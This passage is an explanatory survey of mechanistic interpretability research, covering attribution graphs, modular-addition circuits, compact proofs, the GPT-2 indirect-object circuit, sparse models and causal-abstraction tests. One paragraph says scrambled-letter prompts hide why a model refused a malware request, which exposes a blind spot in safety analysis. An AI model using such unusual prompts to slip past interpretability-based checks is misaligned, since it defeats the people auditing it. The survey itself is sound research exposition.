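Lindsey and colleagues say the graphs gave them "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, though this is their own rough judgement and they say it is difficult to quantify. The published cases come from these successes, so we can't take the Dallas and 36 + 59 examples as typical. Even in the published cases, the graphs capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

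Two of their medical prompts show the difference. In the first, a pregnant woman has high blood pressure, abdominal pain and raised liver enzymes, and the model suggests asking about visual disturbances. The graph contains features for preeclampsia, which isn't mentioned in the prompt. Suppressing them changed the suggestion to decreased appetite, a symptom of another diagnosis that was active in the graph. In the second, a man has fatigue and shortness of breath, and the model suggests asking about chest pain. That is a sensible way to distinguish the two heart conditions in the graph, but the researchers couldn't tell whether the model chose the question for that reason.

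Error terms are one cause of failure. They appear in the graph as nodes with no inputs, so a path traced back from the output ends when it reaches one. In one graph that Ameisen and colleagues present as representative, 61% of the influence on the output could be traced through features to the prompt, and the rest began at error nodes. With a separate transcoder for each layer, only 37% could be traced.

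Errors can also hide the whole explanation. When Haiku refused a malware request written in scrambled letters, almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node, so the researchers couldn't trace what triggered the refusal. A transcoder is likely to imitate the model worst on text unlike its training data. This is a serious weakness for safety work, because people trying to get around a model's safeguards often write unusual prompts.

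The absence of a feature is also hard to interpret. When Haiku writes a rhyming couplet, features for the rhyme word, such as "rabbit", are sometimes active before the second line begins. Activating such features in 25 other poems made the model end the line with the chosen word 70% of the time, which is good evidence that it can plan ahead. But the researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. In the others, the model may not have planned, or the transcoder may have lacked a feature for the planned word.

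Ameisen and colleagues also measured how well the graphs predict the effects of interventions in general. They ranked pairs of features by the first feature's influence on the second in the graph, and by how much the second changed when they switched off the first. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.72, where 1 would be perfect agreement. They also made the same changes in the local replacement model and the original model. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the normalised squared error was already about 0.4. The differences grew considerably over later layers. Connections between nearby layers are therefore more reliable than long chains through the whole model, which need to be tested separately.

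The graphs also take "considerable time and effort" to understand, according to Ameisen and colleagues, even after pruning and with an interface built for the purpose.

### Attention and inactive features

Fixing the attention weights makes the influences linear, but the graph can't explain why the model moved information from one place to another. Ameisen and colleagues give the example "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which Haiku completes with "Sally". The graph shows that the earlier "Sally" promotes the answer, but it leaves out the interesting part, which is that an attention head attended to that "Sally" because the word before it was "Aunt".

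The same thing happens with a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The graph traces the answer "B" to a feature that is active on the correct option, but not to anything that explains how the model identified 1945 as correct. Ameisen and colleagues call the graphs "essentially useless" in cases like this, and they found many of them.

In principle, researchers can also trace attention. The query and the key each come from a sum of features, so their attention score splits into one term for every pair of features. If 100 features are active at each of two positions, a single head has 10,000 pairs. The relevant behaviour may also be spread over several heads. Barez and colleagues cite work from 2024 and 2025 suggesting that the heads that copy repeated phrases, such as "Aunt Sally", belong to larger circuits of interacting features. But they list as an open question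 whether cross-layer transcoders can be extended to attention without becoming less useful as explanations.

Another approach is to simplify the attention. Barez and colleagues describe a 2026 study by Draye and colleagues, who fine-tuned a trained language model so that each head attended to only a few tokens. Its performance stayed close to the original's, and its attribution graphs had fewer components between one feature and the next. This seems promising, but the graphs describe the fine-tuned model rather than the original.

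Graphs also leave out features whose inactivity affects the output. When asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, Haiku answers "Basketball", but when asked about Michael Batkin, it responds that it can't find such a person. Lindsey and colleagues found that features for "can't answer" are active by default and that features for familiar people suppress them. The answer about Jordan therefore depends partly on inactive features, which the standard graph omits. The researchers found these features by comparing the two prompts.

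Their interventions mostly supported this account. Activating the "known answer" features made the model name a seemingly random sport for Batkin. However, activating the "unknown name" features wasn't enough to make it refuse to answer about Jordan, so the circuit they found is incomplete.

### One prompt at a time

Changing a prompt can change which features are active, where the attention heads attend and how large the errors are, so each prompt needs a new graph. Even prompts with the same answer may have different features in their graphs. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all twelve. A group labelled "say *during*" would therefore contain different features from one graph to the next, and a researcher who saw only the labels might think the model always does the same thing.

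A feature found in one graph can still help explain other outputs. The "6 and 9" feature from the addition problem is also active in a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model has to predict the year, 1995 (36 + 1959). When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature with one for adding two numbers ending in 9, the prediction changed to 1998. This shows that the model uses the same step in at least two very different settings, but it doesn't explain how the model recognises that a citation calls for addition.

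Ameisen and colleagues say that circuit research should ultimately find units and connections that are valid everywhere, and that their own graphs are only "locally valid". A transcoder's weights are the same for every prompt, so they could in principle describe such connections, but the researchers found most of these connections hard to understand.

### Open models and other kinds of graph

Anthropic has since released *circuit-tracer*, an open-source library for making attribution graphs, developed by Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski of its fellows programme. According to its PyPI page, the library works with any model that has suitable transcoders, and users can change a feature's strength to see how this affects the output. Users can also explore graphs on Neuronpedia, an interpretability website, where Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues report replications and extensions by researchers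 from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind.

Barez and colleagues find that few studies have used cross-layer transcoders. Besides the open-source work, they name one on how a model judges that one number is greater than another and one on multilingual representations. They think this is probably partly because the transcoders are hard to train. A transcoder for *L* layers needs *L*(*L* + 1)/2 sets of output vectors, which is 171 for 18 layers but 3,240 for 80. Ameisen and colleagues estimated that training one would take about 210 hours on an Nvidia H100 chip for the 2-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2, and about 3,844 hours for the 9-billion-parameter version. The same transcoder works for every prompt, so the training time per graph falls as researchers make more graphs.

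Researchers can also find a circuit for one prompt without a replacement model. They run the original model on the prompt and on an altered version, then estimate how much the output would change if a connection carried its value from the altered run. Edge attribution patching estimates this for every connection at once by multiplying the difference between the two values by a gradient. Barez and colleagues report that a 2026 study extended a more accurate version of this method to individual prompts and found small, faithful circuits even for complex user questions. These circuits have no transcoder errors, but their nodes are usually whole attention heads and feed-forward layers, which are much harder to label than features.

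In 2025, Ameisen and colleagues found that transcoder features did substantially better than neurons on their measures of interpretability and reconstruction. But the neuron circuits that other researchers found in 2026 suggest that explaining an output may not always require a transcoder, so neurons could be a compromise.

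## Has the full logic of any network been recovered?

Researchers have recovered something close to the full logic of a few very small networks, each trained on a single task. For language models, they have detailed accounts of individual tasks and some early attempts to describe all the weights. A readable description of the weights would apply to every prompt, unlike an attribution graph, which applies to only one.

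### Adding numbers on a circle

The best-known case is a network that adds numbers modulo 113, so counting restarts at 0 after 112 and 100 + 20 = 7. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a transformer with one layer, four attention heads and 512 neurons on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. The network learned to add nearly all the other pairs correctly, and they worked out how from its weights.

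The network turns each number into an angle and stores the angle's cosine and sine, which are the coordinates of a point on a circle. It then adds the angles using two identities from school trigonometry:

cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y*

sin(*x* + *y*) = sin *x* cos *y* + cos *x* sin *y*

Suppose there are only 12 numbers, spaced 30 degrees apart as on a clock face. To add 10 and 5, we start with their angles, 300° and 150°. The cosines are 0.5 and −0.87, and the sines are −0.87 and 0.5. The identities give a cosine of 0 and a sine of 1 for the sum, which is the position of 3, at 90°. This is correct, since 15 is 3 more than 12. The network scores each candidate answer by the cosine of the angle between it and this point, so 3 scores 1, its neighbours 2 and 4 score 0.87, and 9 scores −1.

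With 113 numbers on one circle, the points would be only about 3 degrees apart and the right answer would score barely higher than its neighbours. The network therefore uses five circles, on which consecutive numbers are 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 steps apart, where a step is 1/113 of a full turn. On the first circle, the right answer scores 1 and an answer that is 8 too high scores 0.998, because 8 × 14 = 112 steps, one short of a full turn. On the second, the same wrong answer scores −0.99. If all five circles count equally, the right answer totals 5 and this wrong one totals 1.4.

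Nanda and colleagues tested this account by replacing parts of the network with the computations they were thought to perform. Of the 512 neurons, 433 closely followed a simple formula in the sines and cosines of a single circle. Replacing those neurons' activations with the formula's values raised the loss by only 3% and didn't change the accuracy. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output scores made the loss much worse, but keeping only those five cut the loss by 70%.

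That improvement supports the algorithm, but it also means that the account leaves out something else the network does, which slightly harms its predictions. The paper's claim to have "fully" reverse engineered the algorithm seems fair as an explanation of how the network gets its answers right, but less fair as a description of everything the weights do.

Though it wasn't built for this purpose, the account also explained why the network's accuracy on other pairs jumped long after it had memorised its training pairs, a pattern researchers call grokking. Nanda and colleagues tracked the five frequencies during training and found that the circuit had formed gradually, well before the jump. Accuracy jumped while the network was discarding what it had memorised.

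### The clock and the pizza

A similar network trained on the same task may use a different algorithm. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained networks to add modulo 59 and called the algorithm described above "the Clock". The Clock needs to multiply values from one input by values from the other, which an attention layer can do. When the researchers held the attention weights constant, the network still placed the numbers on circles, but it averaged the two inputs' points instead of adding their angles.

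On our circle of 12 numbers, the midpoint between 1 and 2 lies at 45°. The midpoint between 10 and 5 lies at 225°, directly opposite. Every pair that adds up to 3 has its midpoint on the line through these two directions, and every other answer has its own line. The network only has to determine which line the midpoint is closest to. The regions around the lines look like slices of a pizza, so Zhong and colleagues called this algorithm the Pizza.

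Unlike the Clock, the Pizza can't distinguish between the sums of pairs that are opposite each other on the circle. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the sums are 8 and 10. Pairs that are almost opposite have midpoints near the centre, so they should get weaker scores, and they did in the network with constant attention. When the researchers reduced that network to one circle at a time, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in its scores and the Clock formula about 75%. A single circle gave the right answer for only 32.8% of pairs, but three together reached 91.4%, because pairs that are opposite on one circle needn't be opposite on another.

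Zhong and colleagues also found networks that used neither algorithm, and small changes in width or attention strength could switch a network between the two. So even a perfect account of one network may not apply to another. Whether the two algorithms are different depends on the level of description. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues for one abstract algorithm behind the different circuits. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found the trigonometric method in a model that generates images, so the method isn't limited to transformers that process text.

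### Grading an explanation by a proof

If we understand a network, we should be able to prove how well it performs without trying every input. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) uses this idea to measure how good an explanation is. A better explanation should allow a shorter proof of a tight bound, meaning a guaranteed accuracy close to the true one.

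"Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability" tests its method on 151 small transformers that return the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each has one attention head, no MLP layers and 8,320 weights. The simplest way to prove their accuracy is to run them on all 16.8 million possible inputs, which requires no understanding of how they work. This takes about 2⁴⁷ arithmetic operations and establishes an average accuracy of 99.92%.

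The explanation is that the head gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number just below it, then copies whatever it attends to. The order of the numbers hardly matters. These facts let Gross and colleagues check only sequences with at most three different numbers. Their proof takes about 2²⁵ operations, roughly 4 million times fewer than checking every sequence, and guarantees an accuracy of 95.3%. Shorter proofs that rely more heavily on the explanation take about 2²¹ operations, but the best of the main ones guarantees only about 70%.

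The guarantee falls because the explanation doesn't match the weights exactly. A proof that doesn't analyze the remaining differences has to allow for them combining in the most damaging way possible, even if they usually have almost no effect. With one crude method of bounding them, the guaranteed accuracy dropped to 0.0003%, far below the 1.6% that random guessing would achieve. Gross and colleagues call these differences "structureless errors" and identify them as a key obstacle, because the worst case can grow quickly as errors pass through more components.

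In a comparison of 102 types of proof, shorter proofs relied on more understanding of the network, and there was some evidence that more faithful understanding gave tighter bounds. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) points out that the method can grade any mechanistic explanation, however researchers arrived at it. The measure is global because the guarantee covers the whole distribution of inputs. A loose bound doesn't mean the explanation is poor, because a better proof might have used the same explanation to get a tighter bound.

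### One task in GPT-2 small

The classic case for language models, *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), covers one task. It studies how GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model OpenAI released in 2019, continues an unfinished sentence like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object, and the model assigns it a higher probability than "John" in 99.3% of such sentences.

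They found a circuit of 26 attention heads, out of 144, in seven groups. The main path has three steps:

1. At the second "John", some heads attend to the first one and record that the name has occurred before.
2. Other heads carry this information to the end of the sentence, where it steers attention away from "John".
3. The "name mover" heads therefore attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output.

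Wang and colleagues found the circuit by working backwards from the output with a method called path patching. They replaced the signal from one head to another with the signal the first head produces for a sentence containing three unrelated names, and measured how far the model's preference for "Mary" fell.

"Interpretability in the Wild" measured faithfulness by the gap between the model's scores for the two names in a sentence, which averages 3.56 in the full model. Replacing the output of every head outside the circuit with its average over sentences with unrelated names changed the gap by 0.46, so the circuit achieved 87% of the model's performance. But a simpler circuit, which left out two of the circuit's seven groups of heads, changed the gap by only 0.1, so high faithfulness doesn't show that a circuit is complete.

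One reason is that the model has backup heads. When Wang and colleagues disabled all the name movers, the gap shrank by only 5% because other heads compensated. They included eight of these backup heads in the circuit and then ran a harder test, removing the same heads from the circuit and the full model to see whether both changed in the same way. The circuit's 26 heads have about 67 million subsets, too many to test. For random subsets, the circuit and the model stayed close, but a search for bad cases found subsets where their gaps differed by up to 3.09, nearly as much as the original gap of 3.56. They couldn't explain these large differences.

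The circuit also leaves out the feed-forward layers, which keep running normally in the test. The model can still do the task without almost any one of these layers, but it fails when all those after the first are removed. The score also compares only two names. The model gives "Mary" an average probability of 49%, and the circuit doesn't explain why the model predicts a name there.

Still, the circuit suggested a way to make the model fail. If the model works by detecting repeated names, repeating "Mary" as well should cause errors. With an extra sentence about Mary, the model gave "John" a higher probability than "Mary" 23% of the time, compared with less than 1% before. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that someone could have thought of this without knowing the circuit.

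### Global weights and interference

One could try to describe a language model on all inputs by reading the fixed connections between its features. Each feature reads from latent space along an input direction and writes to it along an output direction. The dot product of one feature's output direction with another's input direction gives the weight between them, which is the same for every prompt. Researchers call these global or virtual weights. In principle, a table of them would describe much of what the model does, as source code describes a program.

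In practice, superposition fills the table with meaningless connections. Take the three features that share two neurons, with directions 120 degrees apart, and suppose a later feature should respond only to the first. It reads along the first feature's direction, so its weights for the three are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. The two negative weights are by-products of the overlap, even though they make the second and third features appear to suppress the later one. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, consider such interference weights a central obstacle to moving from single examples to the whole model. They say avoiding them was their main reason for studying attribution graphs.

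Some of the confusing weights are large, so deleting only the small weights would leave them in place. Transformer Circuits Thread's *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* tries two ways of sorting the weights. One estimates how much each weight affects the function the model computes. The other removes weights one at a time and checks whether the model's predictions get worse. A weight is probably interference if it makes no difference or if removing it improves the predictions.

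But this depends on the inputs. If only one of our three features is ever active at a time, the two negative weights never matter, because the network turns negative readings into zero. If the first two occur together, the response to the first is halved. So an account that leaves out interference may be accurate for ordinary text but wrong for unusual text, where the interference could change the output. The number of connections is also a difficulty, since a dictionary of 10 million features has about 100 trillion ordered pairs of features.

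### Splitting the weights instead of the activations

Parameter decomposition splits each weight matrix into a sum of pieces, each of which reads one direction and writes one direction. It looks for pieces that the model needs on only a few inputs.

A simple example is a matrix that copies a two-number activation unchanged. We can split it into a piece that copies the first number and a piece that copies the second. We can also split it into a piece that copies the part of the activation along (0.6, 0.8) and a piece that copies the part along (−0.8, 0.6), since these add up to the same matrix. If the only activations that occur are (3, 0) and (0, 2), the method favors the first split because it needs only one piece for each input, while the second needs both.

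*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun et al., 2026) applied this idea to a small language model. Its method, VPD, is the third in a series. The first (Braun et al., 2025) needed too much compute for large networks, and the second (Bushnaq et al., 2025) scaled better but had not yet been used to decompose a full language model. VPD adds a stricter test. Suppose one piece adds 5 to a score and another subtracts 5. Removing both changes nothing, so someone using a simple test would conclude that the model uses neither. VPD trains the pieces so that the output stays about the same when any combination of supposedly unneeded pieces is removed, including combinations that an optimiser picks to change the output most. This resembles the compact proofs, which also allow for the worst case in whatever the explanation leaves out.

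The model had four layers and 67 million parameters, but about 39 million were in the embedding table, which Bushnaq and colleagues did not decompose. They ended up with about 10,000 pieces in use, of which an average of 205 mattered at any one token. Many of the pieces were active on recognisable kinds of text. The pieces also covered attention, which transcoders leave unexplained, and some spanned several heads.

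The loss shows how much the decomposition preserves, and the last column gives the share of its training after which the original model predicted equally well:

| Version of the model | Loss | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unneeded pieces removed by random amounts | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only the needed pieces | 2.94–3.02 | 8–12% |

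The last row matters most for explanation because it describes the model we would have if the list of needed pieces were complete. That model predicts text about as well as the original did a tenth of the way through training. This may still be a good result by the standards of the field (few other methods report the figure), but much of what the original learned later is missing. The pieces also fail under strong attack. After 20 steps of searching for a damaging combination, the outputs differed moderately from the original's, and after 160 steps they bore little relation to them. Bushnaq and colleagues report this and argue that complete robustness wouldn't necessarily be desirable.

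The pieces are the same for every input, so the description is global in that sense. But Bushnaq and colleagues explain behaviour by tracing how the pieces interact on particular inputs, as in their case study of how the model closes brackets. They have described the model's parts more than the full procedure those parts carry out. They used this description to edit part of the model's handling of emotions by hand, with predictable results, which is good evidence for the pieces involved.

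*Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) demonstrates a related method on Qwen-3-8B, a model more than 100 times larger. The method ties each piece to the activation features it reads or writes. It recovers some mechanisms behind the indirect object circuit, which is far from a full description of the model. Judging the pieces by their effect on the matrix under study, instead of on the final output, makes the method easier to scale, but it also makes the pieces depend on the chosen features, so they may inherit any faults in those features.

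### Training a network to be readable

Another option is to train a network that is easier to understand. In the OpenAI study *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on Python code and forced most of the weights to be zero. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron had few connections.

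They tested the models on 20 simple tasks, such as choosing whether to end a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that still performed well with everything else frozen at its average value. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of ordinary, dense models with the same overall loss. Deleting the circuit while keeping the rest severely harmed performance, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

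The quotation-mark circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first to find the opening mark and the second to copy its type to the end of the string. This is probably the clearest explanation yet of a behaviour in a language model. But the circuit's main components have 41 connections to the rest of the network and the circuit uses only 9 of them, so a global account would also have to explain the other 32.

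An explanation of how one model counts brackets correctly predicted a failure on inputs outside the original task. The model estimates how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal for open brackets over the preceding text, so a very long list should dilute the signal. Gao and colleagues found that the model failed to close the outer bracket of long nested lists. Similarly capable dense models made the same mistake.

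However, Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run, and they think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable models. For a fixed total size, a sparser model is easier to read but worse at predicting text. Increasing the total size improves this trade-off, but nobody had yet kept the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights.

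Sparse models might still help to explain dense ones. In preliminary experiments, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with "bridges" that translate between their activations. When they changed the sparse model's activations for quotation-mark type and translated the change to the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to write a single quotation mark. It isn't clear how much of a dense model's computation can be translated this way. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in sparse models can be interpreted individually, which is not true of dense models.

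### The largest complete account

The network that adds modulo 113 is the largest one described here with a nearly complete account. Its layer sizes imply about 227,000 weights, and the 70-billion-parameter version of LLaMA-2 has about 300,000 times as many. The adding network has 12,769 possible inputs, whereas a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ sequences of only ten tokens.

The adding network differs from a language model in more than size. It does one thing, which people already knew how to describe mathematically, whereas nobody has a formula for what a language model should write next. The models that Bushnaq and colleagues and Gao and colleagues studied are far closer to a chatbot in this respect, and the researchers have explained selected behaviours of those models. Each of the three circuits that Gao and colleagues interpreted by hand took a researcher about a day,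 even though the team had picked tasks that looked simple.

Gao and colleagues hope to build a series of readable models up to the ability of GPT-3, released in 2020, and to look for the same patterns in larger models. They acknowledge that more capable models may perform complex tasks in ways that no simple description can capture. For the most capable models, they suggest training a sparse counterpart that covers only a narrow but important behaviour, such as deception.

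## Can several different explanations fit the same network?

Even for a network with a handful of neurons, researchers have found thousands of explanations that pass the same tests but contradict each other. The tests mostly come from causal abstraction, a formal account of what it means for a network to carry out an algorithm. Papers on circuits still usually refer to "the circuit" for a task, as if there could be only one.

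### Swapping a value between two inputs

In causal abstraction, a mapping links each variable in an algorithm to some part of the network's state. The network implements the algorithm if changing a variable has the same effect in both. To change a variable, researchers usually run the algorithm and the network on a "source" input and record the variable's value and the activation that is supposed to hold it. They then run both on a "base" input, insert the recorded values, and compare the outputs. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of these swaps for which the outputs agree.

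We can try this on the three-word filter. One algorithm for it computes "A and B", then blocks the message if that is true or C is present. Let the base be an empty message and the source a message containing only A and B. "A and B" is true for the source, so when we insert that value into the run on the base, the algorithm blocks the empty message.

Suppose we think a certain neuron in the filter's network holds "A and B". If we're right, copying its activation from the source makes the network block the empty message too. But if the filter is the version that combines "A or C" with "B or C", and the neuron holds "A or C", the network still lets the message pass. The eight possible messages give 64 pairs of base and source. If the neuron holds "A and B", the network's output matches the algorithm's on all 64 pairs. If it holds "A or C", the outputs still match on 44, so a wrong explanation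 can score 69% on this test.

A variable may also be spread over many neurons. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, introduced distributed alignment search (DAS) to find such variables. The researcher picks an algorithm, a layer, and how many coordinates the variable should take up. DAS then works as follows:

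1. It rotates the base and source activations into new coordinates.
2. It copies the coordinates assigned to the variable from the source to the base.
3. It rotates the result back and runs the rest of the network.
4. If the output differs from the algorithm's, gradient descent adjusts the rotation. The network's own weights stay fixed.

For example, DAS might learn a rotation whose first coordinate is the strength of the French direction, (0.6, 0.8), and whose second is the strength of the perpendicular direction, (−0.8, 0.6). A base activation of (4, −3) becomes (0, −5), and a source activation of (3, 4) becomes (5, 0). Copying the source's first coordinate into the base gives (5, −5), which rotates back to (7, 1). Patching along a probe's direction uses the same arithmetic, but a probe learns its direction from labels, while DAS learns it from the results of the swaps.

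Geiger and colleagues found perfect alignments in two experiments, one on whether two things are equal and one on whether one word entails another, as "dog" entails "animal". But when they examined the second more closely, they could break the supposed "entails" variable down into representations of the individual words, so the perfect alignment had not established what the network represented.

### Thousands of explanations for one small network

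In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux, Portet and colleagues studied networks so small that they could list the candidate explanations. Their main example has two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. It computes "exclusive or" (XOR), which is 1 if exactly one input is 1.

They first looked for circuits by testing every sub-network, and found 85 that still computed XOR perfectly with everything else removed. They then assigned a logic gate to each neuron in every way that fitted its activations. Each circuit had 535.8 such interpretations on average, or about 45,500 in total. They also worked in the other direction, starting from two candidate algorithms and searching the network for their variables. This gave 159 mappings with perfect scores on the swap test, including some for each algorithm.

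In another network of the same size, one neuron can be interpreted in two ways. Its activation is highest when both inputs are 0, lower when only one is 1, and lowest when both are 1. The neuron detects "neither" if we put the cut-off between the first two levels, and "not both" if we put it between the last two. A second neuron in the same layer can be interpreted in the same two ways. XOR is true when "not both" is true and "neither" is false, so an explanation needs one neuron for each. Méloux and colleagues list 24 interpretations of one circuit in this network. In half of them, the first neuron detects "not both" and the second detects "neither", and in the other half the roles are reversed.

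Some of the disagreement arises because Méloux and colleagues allowed only logic gates as descriptions of the neurons. The neurons could instead be described as registering how many inputs are 1, which would cover both interpretations. But most interpretability research imposes a similar restriction when it turns a graded activation into a label such as "French". The restriction also doesn't explain why there were 85 working circuits.

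As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of mappings rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one mapping.

Training a network to compute several gates at once reduced the number of valid explanations, though with no clear further decline after four gates. This gives some hope for language models, which have to use the same neurons for far more tasks. But Méloux and colleagues also found 3,209 valid circuits in just the last few layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten 0s from 1s. They accept that the problem may not carry over to LLMs, but it seems fair to ask, as they do, that anyone who believes it disappears at scale show why.

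### Any network, any algorithm

The original DAS allows only rotations. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if the mapping can be any reversible function, any network matches any algorithm for the task it solves, under a few assumptions. The two strongest are that different inputs always produce different activations at every layer, and that for each possible output, every layer has some activation that would produce it. The others are that the inputs can be listed one by one, that the algorithm's steps fit the order of the network's layers, and that the network solves the task.

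The filter shows roughly why this is true. Suppose one layer only stores the message, as a number from 0 to 7, and all the logic comes later. A reversible function can sort these numbers by whether the message contains A and B. A swap may then require the empty message with "A and B" set to true. No such message exists, but the function can turn this combination into a spare number that the later layers will block, such as 6.1 if they round it to 6. The layer now passes every swap for "A and B", although the function does the logic and the layer only stores the message. With a different function, the same layer would pass every swap for "A or C".

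Sutter and colleagues then trained such mappings on the task from the GPT-2 circuit, choosing between "Mary" and "John". They used open language models from the Pythia family, with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Their algorithm has one variable, which records whether the person giving something is the first or the second one named. The mapping, a small reversible neural network, reached 100% accuracy on swaps at the middle layer, even in models with random weights, which can't do the task.

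The fully trained models with 31 million and 70 million parameters also fail at the task. The mapping still matched them to the algorithm, though less accurately than it matched the random models. The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task at around training step 3,000, but the most complex mapping matched it to the algorithm almost perfectly at every stage of training. A linear mapping came close only in the fully trained model.

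In practice, researchers can't match every algorithm to every network. The theorem shows that a mapping exists, but not that anyone can learn it from limited data. In a smaller experiment, one algorithm's score stayed at about 50% with every mapping that Sutter and colleagues tried, although they suspect a larger mapping would have succeeded. In the Pythia experiment, the mapping failed when the test sentences contained names it hadn't been trained on. Still, if a random network can score 100%, a high score isn't enough to show that a model implements an algorithm. The same objection applies to SAE features, which can also look sensible in random networks.

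### Would stricter rules leave one explanation?

If we allow only linear mappings, the theorem no longer applies. But networks don't represent everything linearly (the days of the week lie on a circle), so linear mappings would miss some real variables. Sutter and colleagues tend to trust the linear results, because those results tracked the model's performance during training, but they admit they can't justify this formally. Even linear mappings sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy on the task, which suggests the mapping had learned some of the task.

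Linear mappings can also find variables that a model doesn't use. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine a model with an extra neuron that records whether a sentence's subject is masculine or feminine but has no effect on anything. The model also has a direction that determines whether the next verb is singular or plural. Suppose that the gender neuron is −3 for "The man next to the counter" and 3 for "The woman next to the counter". The number direction is −1 for both, so the model continues both with "is".

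If we swap along the diagonal between the two directions, with "woman" as the source, the activation for "man" moves from (−3, −1) to (0, 2) and the model outputs "are". This seems to show that feminine subjects take plural verbs. We could catch this mistake from the model's ordinary outputs, but not from the swap alone. *Parasite Features* reports that DAS also found spurious variables in two real tasks, grammatical agreement and adding two-digit numbers, when it used linear mappings only slightly more flexible than rotations.

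In *Perturbation*, Rozner and Shain (2026) conclude that linear DAS is both too flexible, since it finds structure in untrained models, and not flexible enough, since it misses structure that isn't linear. Instead of using a mapping, they fine-tune a model on one altered example, such as "tall" in place of "taller", and see which other words change with it. In one trained model, the changes separated comparatives like "taller" from nouns like "teacher" with a score of 0.89, compared with 0.52 with random weights and 0.5 for chance. This is good evidence that the trained model treats the two groups differently, but it doesn't show the steps by which it does so.

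Another option is to prefer the simplest explanation that fits. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues, 2026) formalises this by defining a good explanation as a short description that stays consistent with the model's behaviour. Méloux and colleagues doubt that simplicity is enough to choose between explanations. In their experiments it didn't single out one explanation, and they question whether we should reject a completely different account because it has one more node. A network also doesn't necessarily compute its output in the simplest way. Someone who wanted the simplest account of how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 might have chosen carrying the 1, but that isn't what its attribution graph shows.

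Requiring a mapping to work on new inputs is more promising, since this test exposed the mapping that failed on new names. It wouldn't have exposed every faulty mapping, because the mappings for random models did work on new sentences with familiar names.

The remedy also depends on why several explanations fit. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) separates two causes. In underspecification, the evidence is too weak to choose between explanations, and allowing fewer kinds of explanation helps. In overdetermination, the network has several mechanisms that could each produce the output alone, and researchers need more targeted interventions. For example, if a message contains A, B and C, either "A and B" or C may be enough. An explanation that mentions only one of the mechanisms is incomplete rather than false. Some of the 85 XOR circuits may be incomplete explanations of this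 kind.

Finally, we could accept several explanations as valid. Méloux and colleagues point out that physicists have two formulations of classical mechanics, the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian, which start from different quantities and make identical predictions. Some defenders of DAS have similarly argued that an explanation is good enough if it lets people predict and control the model. Accepting two explanations works if they agree about every possible experiment. The two formulas for the filter don't, so we should do the swap before calling both valid.

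### Whose categories are they?

Pafla and colleagues' more basic objection is that the categories, labels and groupings in an explanation come from people. Earlier, rule-based AI struggled because its designers had to decide in advance which objects and relations existed. Neural networks succeeded partly by avoiding that step, but people have to make those decisions again when they explain a network. The "Texas" group in the Dallas graph is one example. Pafla and colleagues, following Smith, call it an inscription error to treat such a choice as a discovery about the model.

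They contrast a chatbot with a scoring rule that a clinic might use to decide which chest-pain patients to fast-track. An abnormal ECG adds 1 point, a raised level of troponin (a blood marker of heart damage) adds 1, being over 65 adds 0.5, and a clear non-cardiac cause subtracts 1. Patients with 2 points or more qualify. A patient over 65 with an abnormal ECG has 1.5 points, so a raised troponin result would bring the total to 2.5 and qualify them. People supplied these categories too, but that does no harm here because the rule is defined in terms of them. Staff can change one fact and know how the decision will be affected. A chatbot can give its reasons in the same terms, but nothing guarantees that its answer depends on those reasons as the clinic's score does.

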